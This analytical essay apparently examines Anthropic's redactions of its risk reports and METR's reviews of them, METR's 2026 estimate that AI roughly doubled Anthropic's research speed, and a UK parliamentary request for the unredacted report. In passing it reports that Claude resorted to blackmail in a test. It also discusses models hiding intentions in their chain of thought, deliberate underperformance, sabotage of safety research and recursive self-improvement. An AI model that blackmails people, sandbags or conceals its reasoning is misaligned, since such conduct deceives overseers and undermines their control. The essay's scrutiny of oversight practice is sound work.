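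| Materiality | Do any of the cuts affect METR's disagreements with the report? | Only some details about how the models differ are material to its assessment |

The redacted passages covered how Anthropic filters its training data, how it trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and how far its internal research had progressed. Anthropic said it made the cuts to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that the redacted text fell into these categories and found the redactions "justified on balance".

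METR didn't say which reason applied to which redaction. Misuse is a plausible reason for hiding the details of data filtering, but the other three subjects seem to have been redacted mainly for commercial reasons. METR's explanation supports this, since METR weighed transparency against "this competitive interest" and wrote that the missing details would plausibly benefit Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic openly gave a commercial reason, which it had not done in its 2023 essay on publishing research.

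METR's impression was that publishing each missing detail would have brought little benefit to transparency or safety, or would even have done harm. This judgment is harder to evaluate because METR couldn't show readers its reasoning without revealing the details.

### The cut that mattered

One set of redactions did affect the argument. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, arguing in part that the model could not be dramatically more capable than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. It supported this comparison with an estimate of "effective compute", which measures how much computation a fixed set of methods would have needed to produce an equally good model. If a developer doubles the number of operations and finds methods that make each one three times as productive, effective compute grows sixfold.

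Anthropic had a sensible commercial reason to hide this number. If a rival learned of the sixfold growth and guessed from Anthropic's hardware that the number of operations had doubled, it could work out that Anthropic's methods had become three times as efficient. It would then know how far behind it was, even without knowing what the methods were.

METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the missing information for both this comparison and the one between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. In the final version, Anthropic told readers that it had shared an estimate of the growth in effective compute and added some details about how the two Opus models differed. Anthropic withheld the estimate itself, which METR thought was right.

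This was an improvement, because readers now knew what kind of evidence had been cut. They still couldn't evaluate it themselves and had to trust METR, which could evaluate it only in part. Anthropic explained how it had estimated the efficiency of its methods, and whether Opus 4's final score on a programming test fitted the trend from early in its training. But METR noted in an appendix that it couldn't verify the compute estimates directly, so it had to trust Anthropic on them. METR also relied on redacted information when it agreed that the low-risk conclusion applied to Opus 4.1.

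### What the review uncovered beyond the cuts

METR also asked Anthropic to confirm ten assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability and that the model's written reasoning was not misleadingly innocent. METR published the assumptions but was not allowed to publish Anthropic's answers. To check the answers, it arranged to interview employees who hadn't seen them, but it had completed only one interview by the time it finished the review. METR found no substantial inconsistencies, though an interview with one volunteer is a weak check on Anthropic's answers.

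METR obtained more information through follow-up questions. It asked for evidence on the accuracy of Anthropic's monitoring, a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report. Anthropic said it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage.

METR's most useful question was about the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that Anthropic partly relies on to notice bad intentions. If training rewards or penalises what a model writes there, the model may learn to leave such intentions out. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later discussed the problem publicly in the documentation for Claude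 Haiku 4.5.

This is the best evidence in the episode that outside review is worthwhile. Anthropic apparently hadn't known the right answer, so the mistake was unrelated to redaction. A reviewer who checked only whether the redactions were appropriate would have missed it.

METR listed some information as missing from the report, separately from the redactions. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 would have found it very hard to underperform on purpose, because the company had made great efforts to train it for reliable performance. METR objected that Anthropic hadn't described that training. Anthropic also hadn't explained how it decided that sabotaging safety research, or poisoning a later model's training data, would be a complex task. Redactions are marked only where Anthropic wrote a passage and removed it, so information it never wrote down leaves no mark, and METR's four tests don't apply.

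Anthropic also had some control over the review, because a nondisclosure agreement allowed it to read the text before publication. It requested no changes and agreed to link to the review as it stood. METR said both sides informally understood that this check was meant to prevent leaks, and that METR had not changed its conclusions or tone because of it.

### The reports of February 2026

Anthropic used the same procedure for its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. It again gave METR an unredacted copy, along with other materials. Anthropic sent METR one version dated 11 February and a revised one on 3 March. METR reviewed both but recommended that people read its review of the first, because that was the version it had originally received.

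Publishing both reviews is useful disclosure because it lets readers see what the company got wrong at first. If a company corrects its report before anyone outside sees the criticism, readers may give it credit for an argument that a reviewer had to repair.

METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It found several of the supporting claims weak and thought Anthropic's tests might have missed more minor misbehaviour. It added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR had read the redacted passages but still relied partly on this public evidence, which suggests that the passages had not settled the question.

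In May METR published a much harsher review, this time of Anthropic's general risk report for February 2026. METR looked at the section on automated research and development, in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Unlike METR's summaries of the two earlier reviews, its summary of this one didn't mention an assessment of the redactions. METR's complaints were about the evidence Anthropic had chosen to present.

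Much of that evidence came from a survey about how the model was being used inside the company. METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall level of risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially, and so add to the danger, well before it could do all of the research itself.

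METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

Anthropic responded by preparing changes to the report. METR considered these changes in a second version of its opinion, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and still found that the conclusion lacked adequate support. METR said it would write another review if the updated public report differed from what it expected in ways that affected its opinion.

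The miscounted answer is a small error, but it shows a weakness in relying on marked redactions, because a summary can leave out or distort something important without any. Anthropic's summary of the survey counted a blank answer as a "no", and a reader who saw only the summary had little chance of noticing. METR, which had received additional non-public material, did notice.

METR also recommended that Anthropic report other kinds of evidence, including "leading indicators", which are measurements that would show early that AI was speeding up research. Anthropic had such indicators by August, and the results seemed more definite in the public version of its next report than in the private one.

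### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its August risk report on the 14th. It runs to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and covers the company's models as of 15 July. Anthropic disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and that it did not intend to release. It also described mistakes it could have kept quiet about. It had once let unmonitored agents run with access to sensitive resources, and had once trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run.

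*Anthropic Risk Report*, in the newsletter thezvi, says its writer was at first sceptical of these reports but is now grateful for them, because Anthropic revealed a lot that it didn't have to. The praise depends on the assumption that the company is "not silently omitting the worst of it".

The public version did omit one important point about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In that version, Anthropic wrote that its research had accelerated considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), an article on METR's findings, quotes both statements. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. METR used figures from the private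 report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is small. Work that once took a year would take about 185 days at the first rate and 182.5 at the second. But Anthropic's policy uses two as a threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic, describes the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in the July version of the Responsible Scaling Policy. To cross it, Anthropic's models must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to a faster increase in computing power or other inputs.

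The public statement therefore implied that Anthropic was still short of its threshold, while the private one left open that Anthropic had already passed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed what METR called its early warning threshold. According to Brinsa, METR thought that describing the speed-up as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two.

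In Anthropic's defence, the public sentence matched its central estimate, which was below two, and the company had some reason to think the true figure was lower still. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances. A statement that reflects the company's central estimate would probably qualify.

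The public sentence still misled readers about how close the threshold was, because it presented a close call as a plain "no" and people reported it that way. On the day of publication, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported to investors that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast. That matched what Anthropic had published, but it gave readers no sign that the company also found the opposite plausible. The public version doesn't seem to have misled anyone about the overall level of danger, since METR agreed that this was low.

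METR's 2025 tests were meant for redacted passages, but they are a fair standard for this omission too. The omission was small in scope, but it did badly on the other tests. Admitting that the speed-up might exceed a factor of two would not have helped anyone build a weapon or revealed a training method. Competitors might have liked to know the exact estimate, because it could have helped them decide how much to invest in automating their own research. But Anthropic could have kept the estimate secret and still published the sentence about uncertainty. The omission was also material, because it concerned the company's own threshold.

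The public learned about the private wording only because METR had seen both versions, which the policy had not guaranteed. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of a risk report but, as thezvi pointed out, had not done so for this one. METR compared the versions as part of a larger study of research speed at Anthropic, from which it had to omit most of the evidence it found most informative.

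METR had reviewed another part of the August report a little earlier, on less favourable terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part of that review or blocked it, but did neither. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR had the right to tell readers if it did so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. Anthropic could presumably have used this power to remove the private sentence about exceeding a factor of two, and it deserves some credit for leaving that sentence in.

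But METR did not publish the correction until 83 days after the risk report, and nearly four months after the date the report covered. In the same week, according to Cotra, Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Prospective investors got a plainer warning than readers of the August report had, although by then Anthropic had almost three more months of evidence.

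## The METR assessment of November 2026 and the UK Parliament's request

METR compared the two versions of the August report while studying how much AI had sped up Anthropic's own research. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 at Anthropic's invitation, and METR published its assessment on 5 November. In 2025 METR had reviewed the passages Anthropic had cut from one of its own reports and found the cuts justified on balance. This time Anthropic made much larger cuts, to METR's report rather than its own.

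### Access and terms

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the study, and they held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also supplied internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of that data, which includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in each area, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. METR called this access unprecedented.

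Anthropic could still decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa notes. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's own test scores for the models that mattered most to its conclusions.

METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions. The redaction terms were the same as for its companion review of the August report, so Anthropic could cut any non-public information and METR could tell readers about the cuts. Without METR's right to disclose cuts, Anthropic could have removed the evidence for a finding without readers knowing it had existed.

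METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. METR relies on donations, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR says on its website that it has also run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

METR's need for access is probably a bigger threat to its independence than money, because METR can do a study like this only if a company lets it in. Amodei had also recommended METR by name as an outside evaluator in September, while the study was under way. But METR doesn't seem to have gone easy on Anthropic. In its companion review, it wrote that the company's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

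### About twice as fast

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said a figure nearer 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised it.

The estimate applies to "well-specified" tasks, which a computer program or a language model can grade. Much of the work in a research laboratory is messier. A model may get much better at fixing a program that fails its tests without getting much better at deciding which experiment to run. METR warned that it might therefore be overstating the acceleration.

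The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

| What METR estimated | Central figure | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
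| Overall rate of improvement on well-specified tasks, compared with the earlier period | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |
| Growth of the capability index, main analysis | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 times (95% confidence interval) |
| The same, with other choices of analysis | – | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times | – |
| Share of the acceleration due to AI | About 80% | "Substantially uncertain", in Bot Mutiny's summary |

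The 95% interval makes the index estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa explains that it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models. The index also depends on the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Other assumptions give figures from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two possible explanations for the estimate of 1.4. The figures may understate Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The first would mean that the headline number is too high, because steady progress looks like a speedup when earlier progress has been understated.

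The unreleased models, however, support the idea of a lasting change. METR placed each of them on the timeline at the date when most Anthropic employees could use it. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and that the pace was otherwise the same as before. This is much harder to argue with the internal models included. Including them also raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

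So the public learned something important from data that Anthropic could have removed. The headline figure revealed less, because Anthropic had already published estimates of a similar size. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.5 or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

METR's judgement that the rate had roughly doubled drew on both the index and evidence that readers can't see. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. They were therefore probably not just finding what they had been looking for, which is a small reason to trust their judgement.

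### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI is responsible, because Anthropic might have bought more chips or hired more researchers. METR said it could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute, but it could not rule out every other explanation. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

METR concluded that factors other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of it by October 2026. It put AI's share at about 80%, which is a subjective guess. If the rate of progress has doubled, the simplest reading is that AI accounts for 80% of the increase, so without AI Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its earlier rate.

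The interviews suggest how AI could have this effect. One researcher said that coding a single idea used to take a day or two, so staff skipped some experiments, and that they now tried far more ideas with AI's help. In informal polls on the company's Slack chat, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which seems right, since people voted by adding emoji to a message. Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, the company could still be improving its models only twice as fast. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the training run to finish, and many of the extra experiments will lead nowhere. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

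METR was also worried that AI progress could keep accelerating through recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build a better one. METR understood that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon. METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would obviously stop progress from speeding up further.

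### What Anthropic removed

METR reported that it could freely share its "highest-level conclusions about risk", but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential material "that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It said the table and notes in the text covered every redaction important to its conclusions. But it warned that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

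Mowshowitz says Anthropic cut the analysis of bottlenecks, among other material. Chan and Huamani report that the redactions also limited METR's ability to give more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

Anthropic's stated reason makes sense for the bottlenecks. A rival that knew what did and didn't hold back Anthropic's research could spend its own money where it would help most. It might learn, for example, to buy more chips for experiments before hiring more people. Rivals can get the general idea from METR's published conclusion, but not this kind of guidance.

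This is also the analysis that an outsider would most like to check, because a doubling that soon runs into a shortage of computing power is much less alarming than one that continues. Mowshowitz thought that a "naive extrapolation" of the findings put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Someone who doubts this would want to know which limits METR considered and why it dismissed them, but the public version omits this information. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists the redactions and METR's restricted access among the report's important limitations, but still considers the central finding significant.

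METR called the redacted evidence more informative than what it could publish, but it also wrote that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure what to make of it. Mowshowitz takes the published index figures as only the part of the argument METR was allowed to make, and assumes the redacted evidence is stronger. He may well be right, but readers who saw everything might instead have become less certain of the estimate without raising it.

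METR recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it, and added that readers now had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions on the social network X. Brinsa, citing the Associated Press, writes that McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say by how much. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to move faster.

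McCandlish's defence was franker than the sentence in METR's report, which mentioned only the risk of accelerating other developers. The two reasons overlap closely here, because a detail that helps another laboratory move faster is almost certainly worth money to a competitor. His concession also shows that Anthropic did not claim an outsider could reproduce METR's result from the published evidence.

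Mowshowitz regretted the redactions but accepted them as necessary to get any report at all. That view is reasonable for a voluntary arrangement, since Anthropic could have refused METR access, but it is a less satisfying answer for a legislature.

### The letters of November and December

On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Pip White, who runs Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland. Byrne gave the company a week to hand over the unredacted report or explain each redaction, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

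White (2026) replied on the deadline, 4 December, and declined to provide the full report or the omitted information. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and called the findings serious. White said the redactions had removed confidential information that was "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other AI developers. White accepted that this made it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called it "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

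White gave one explanation for all the redactions. Anthropic might have had a good reason for not explaining each one, since METR had found some of them hard to describe safely. But METR had produced a table of the important evidence, so Anthropic could at least have told the committee which entries it had cut mainly for commercial reasons and which mainly because they would speed up other developers.

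Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He acknowledged a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it in confidence to a committee whose job is to scrutinise AI developers. He added that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that such companies put competition ahead of public safety.

White's refusal answers Byrne's first letter. Byrne made the confidential request in a second letter, after receiving that refusal. Some news summaries get this order wrong and say that Anthropic has already refused that request. A limited search on 5 December found no answer to the second letter.

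The second request is harder to refuse than the first. Byrne took Anthropic's objection to be about public disclosure, although in the letter White did not distinguish between publishing the material and sharing it privately. A parliamentary committee doesn't train AI models, so its members could accelerate other developers only by leaking what they read. Anthropic had also just shown the same evidence to METR, so it evidently accepts that some people outside the company can see it.

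Anthropic could reply that a leak is a real risk. Some of its training secrets are short enough to pass on in one conversation, as Amodei said in 2023, and every new reader adds to that risk. Byrne did not say who would read the copy or how the committee would protect it. Anthropic could also remove confidential material before METR published, but Byrne's letter included no such check on what the committee might later write. These objections are mostly about terms, though, which the two sides could negotiate. For instance, Anthropic might let a few members read the report without taking a copy away.

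White's letter also gave the committee a reason to keep asking by pointing to Amodei's proposals for AI legislation, which include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Lawmakers who take that proposal seriously need to know how fast the process is going and what might slow it down. Anthropic had cut METR's analysis of what might slow it. Mowshowitz had already urged the US Congress to subpoena the full report, as the journalist Kelsey Piper had suggested.

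On the day White refused the first request, Kaplan published the pretraining losses of Claude models and the rough limit on the computing power most of them had used. METR's data had included pretraining measurements and training compute figures, so some of what Kaplan released may resemble what Anthropic had removed a month earlier. Outsiders can't tell whether any of it is the same. If some of it is, Anthropic changed its mind within weeks about whether those facts were safe to publish, in response to a post by OpenAI's chief scientist and while a parliamentary committee was still waiting for its copy.

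## Do the stated reasons explain what was withheld?

It is hard to tell from any one case why Anthropic withholds something, because the safer choice is usually also the more profitable one. Comparing cases helps, especially the few in which safety and profit conflict.

### The cases side by side

| Case and date | Released | Withheld | Reason given | Did commercial interest favour secrecy? | Could outsiders check the reason? |
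|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-training papers, 2021–22 | Methods, human comparisons | Model weights, training software | Misuse, by implication | Yes | Partly, by testing similar models |
| First Claude, 2022–23 | Nothing until late 2022 | The model | Acceleration | No | Partly: the cost is visible, the benefit isn't |
| Interpretability, since 2024 | Methods, tools for open models | Claude's size and weights | None specific | Yes | Nothing to check |
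| Biology tests, 2023 | General conclusions | Questions, answers, scores | Misuse | Hardly | Only those Anthropic briefed |
| Software flaws, 2026 | Hashes, totals, some patched flaws | Details of unpatched flaws | Misuse | Hardly | Yes, once the details are public |
| Training data, 2021–26 | Broad categories | Most sources, licensors, exact amounts | None specific | Yes | Nothing to check |
| Training methods, since 2023 | Loss figures and a rough compute limit, in December 2026 | Methods, exact compute | Acceleration | Yes | No |
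| Claude's reasoning, since May 2025 | Summaries | Full text of long reasoning | Misuse, later copying | Yes | Partly, from Anthropic's own test |
| Agent advice and proofs, 2024–26 | Instructions, code, proofs | Training of the models behind the proofs | None specific | Not for the advice and proofs | Nothing to check |
| Pilot risk report, 2025 | Report with marked cuts | Training details, growth in effective compute | Misuse and commercial | Yes | METR could, in part |
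| Risk report, August 2026 | "Not yet by a factor of 2" | The view that a doubling was plausible | None | Unclear | Nothing to check |
| METR's assessment, November 2026 | Conclusions, some data | Most of the key evidence | Acceleration, later also commercial | Yes | Only METR |

Anthropic had a clear commercial interest in secrecy in seven of the twelve cases. In those seven, outsiders could rarely check its stated reason without help from METR or Anthropic. The stated reasons are easiest to check for software flaws, where Anthropic had little commercial interest in secrecy.

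The table can include only omissions that somebody noticed, so it misses any paper that Anthropic finished and never released.

### Anthropic's growth

When Anthropic published its rule on capabilities research in March 2023, it was about to start selling Claude widely. It is now one of the most valuable companies in the world.

| Date | Event | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Anthropic launches Claude publicly | – |
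| September 2023 | Amazon agrees to invest up to $4 billion | – |
| End of 2024 | – | About $1 billion |
| September 2025 | Anthropic raises $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion | More than $5 billion |
| End of 2025 | – | $9 billion |
| May 2026 | Anthropic raises $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion | $47 billion |
| October 2026 | Anthropic publicly files to list its shares | About $81 billion |
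| November 2026 | Anthropic lists on Nasdaq at a valuation of $1.5 trillion | – |

Annualised revenue, or "run-rate", is the sales of a recent period scaled up to a full year. The figures for the end of 2025 and May 2026 come from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and the October figure comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Actual revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, based on quarterly figures that the research firm Sacra took from Anthropic's filing. The listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

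EconoTimes puts Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for computing capacity. That is about eleven times its annualised revenue. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second, because it spent $5 billion on short-term computing. These costs also give Anthropic a strong interest in keeping any advantage over its competitors.

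However, investors can't simply order Anthropic to put profit first. It is a public benefit corporation, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of the people it affects. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board, and a company set up by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic also wasn't short of money before the listing, as it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

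So commercial pressure would have to work mainly through the founders' own choices, though it could still be considerable. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes how analysts might call Anthropic slow and too safe whenever OpenAI releases a stronger model, even if it had good reasons to wait.

The listing also made Anthropic disclose more, though mostly to investors. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and wants AI companies to write a second prospectus for the public.

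### Commercial pressure or more dangerous secrets?

Anthropic discloses less about its models now than it did in 2021, and it cut far more from METR's November 2026 assessment than from its own 2025 pilot report. But it has not become more secretive about everything. It published no risk reports in 2022, so some of today's redactions exist only because Anthropic now writes documents it once wouldn't have written.

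Commercial pressure may explain the growing secrecy. Another explanation is that the withheld information became more dangerous to share, since a method that improved a chatbot in 2022 might improve an autonomous hacker in 2026. We can't tell which is right from the timing, because Anthropic's revenue and its models' abilities rose together. But the two explanations differ on which kinds of information we should expect Anthropic to withhold.

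Some facts, such as the names of the publishers Anthropic pays, the scanning of second-hand books, and the number of layers in Claude 3 Sonnet, interest competitors or lawyers but are hardly dangerous. If danger were the whole explanation, Anthropic would have little reason to hide them.

Anthropic also withheld details of biological weapons and unpatched software flaws. These are dangerous but of little use to a competitor, so commercial pressure doesn't explain why Anthropic withheld them. It also doesn't explain the shorter disclosure deadlines Anthropic announced in November 2026.

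The most awkward cases for Anthropic are those where publishing benefits the company but might speed up AI development. Its instructions for running 1,000 agents and its mathematical proofs are two examples, and Anthropic published both. It may have judged that they would speed up development only slightly, but it has not said so.

However, Anthropic twice held back a product it could have sold. The first was the original Claude in 2022, and the second was Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when the company was already earning billions. The second case suggests that Anthropic was still willing to give up sales after it had grown, although it put a model of the same class on general sale two months later.

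The danger of misuse explains the secrecy about biology and software flaws well, and commercial or legal interest explains the secrecy about training data better than safety does. It is still unclear whether safety or commercial interest better explains the withholding of training methods and METR's evidence. Mowshowitz reads the stock market filing as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. METR was studying this same process, so the evidence Anthropic removed concerns both one of the greatest dangers it warns about and, on Mowshowitz's reading, what its business most depends on, and either would be enough to explain the cuts.

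### The promise not to push the frontier

Anthropic once seemed to have a second policy based on the fear of acceleration. After talking with Dario Amodei, early investors, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, believed that Anthropic would not release models that pushed the frontier. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said did push the frontier.

Critics accuse the company of dropping a promise without saying so. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, was milder in *Asks for Anthropic*, a 2024 list of requests in which he asked the company to confirm whether its Responsible Scaling Policy had replaced the old policy. Some employees have said there was never an explicit commitment, only a priority at the time. The 2023 essay partly supports them, since it commits the company only to being "thoughtful" about demonstrations. But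 several people independently understood Amodei to have promised more than that.

Releasing a leading model and publishing a training method can both spur competitors on. Anthropic relaxed its restraint on releasing leading models, which had cost it sales, but kept its restraint on publishing training methods, which protects its advantage. Whatever Amodei said, if rising danger were driving Anthropic's decisions, both restraints should have become more important as models improved.

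Anthropic could answer that holding back a model achieves little once rivals have something similar, while a method is worth keeping secret until someone else finds it. This is a good defence of releasing Claude in March 2023, when competitors had caught up or nearly caught up. It is a weaker defence of releasing a model that is ahead of everyone else's.

### Safety research kept inside the company

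Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic was the best of the leading developers on safety, and wrote to it because he thought it was the most likely to listen. He asked Anthropic to publish updates on its risk assessments at least quarterly, with low-level details, and to let outside auditors publish what they found. The risk reports and METR's reviews now partly meet these requests.

Stein-Perlman also complained more broadly about Anthropic's publishing. In 2024 he was surprised to find that the company had not committed to publishing its safety research. It had a huge safety team, but he counted only about five papers that year. Co-founder Nick Joseph had said on a podcast that Anthropic publishes its safety research with "as much detail as we can give" and invites other laboratories to reproduce it. Stein-Perlman thought this seemed false, but he gave little weight to a podcast remark.

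He suspected Anthropic of holding back work on resisting attacks, on preventing misuse while a model is running, and on scalable oversight, which means supervising models on tasks that people can't easily judge. He wrote that keeping this research private made sense for a company trying to win a race if the research was commercially useful, but he found the silence "baffling" otherwise.

Some reasons for withholding research are easier to understand. A paper on defences may help attackers, and better oversight can also make a model more capable. Another participant in the discussion had heard that Anthropic was short of people with enough context and discretion to decide whether borderline work was safe to publish. That participant gave a 17% chance that within four years it would seem obvious that Anthropic had avoided publishing alignment research to win the race. The estimate was low partly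 because the participant expected the matter to remain unclear.

In 2025 another critic used the term "safety hoarding" for AI companies keeping safety research to themselves. The critic was confident that leading companies do this but much less sure why, and thought that the effort of writing papers probably explained most of it. Companies might also want to avoid bad publicity or regulation, or to advertise their models as safer than the competition. In an earlier case, a study found that self-driving car companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive edge. When AI companies withhold safety research, their researchers duplicate each other's work, and a less careful company may build a stronger model without the best available safeguards.

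The same critic had asked two Anthropic researchers about this. In 2023 one said that the policy was to publish safety research even if it hurt the company commercially, but that Anthropic didn't publish everything. Two years later the other said that people were "generally very free to publish" and that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it. The two accounts agree with each other, but they are second-hand and come from people with an interest in defending their employer.

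A better test, suggested in a reply to the critic, is whether Anthropic withholds what a company guided only by profit would. Customers will pay for a model that doesn't delete their files, but very little to reduce the risk of a worldwide catastrophe, because everyone else shares the benefit. Such a company would therefore withhold the research that makes its product reliable and publish research on catastrophes. Stein-Perlman's suspicions roughly fit this pattern. Anthropic's record fits it less well, since it published its preference-training methods in 2022 and a paper on a jailbreak in 2024. It has also published embarrassing findings, including that Claude resorted to blackmail in a test, after which many news stories vilified the model.

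Ajeya Cotra's main concern is evidence about risk, whether or not it counts as research. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies' safety claims are currently too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, so hiring auditors to check them would be premature. Cotra would rather companies and outside investigators produce much more concrete evidence and publish enough of it for scientists to reach their own conclusions.

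### The acceleration reason in four premises

A company that keeps secrets for profit doesn't need to justify them to the public. If Anthropic withholds something because it would accelerate AI development, four things have to be true:

1. The information would help other developers build stronger models sooner.
2. That would do harm.
3. The harm would outweigh what is lost when outsiders can't check Anthropic's claims.
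4. No narrower measure, such as a delay, a summary or confidential sharing, would be good enough.

**Would publishing speed others up?** Competitors often make the same discoveries independently, as Chalnev did with one of Anthropic's interpretability methods. Keeping something secret achieves little if rivals already know it or soon will.

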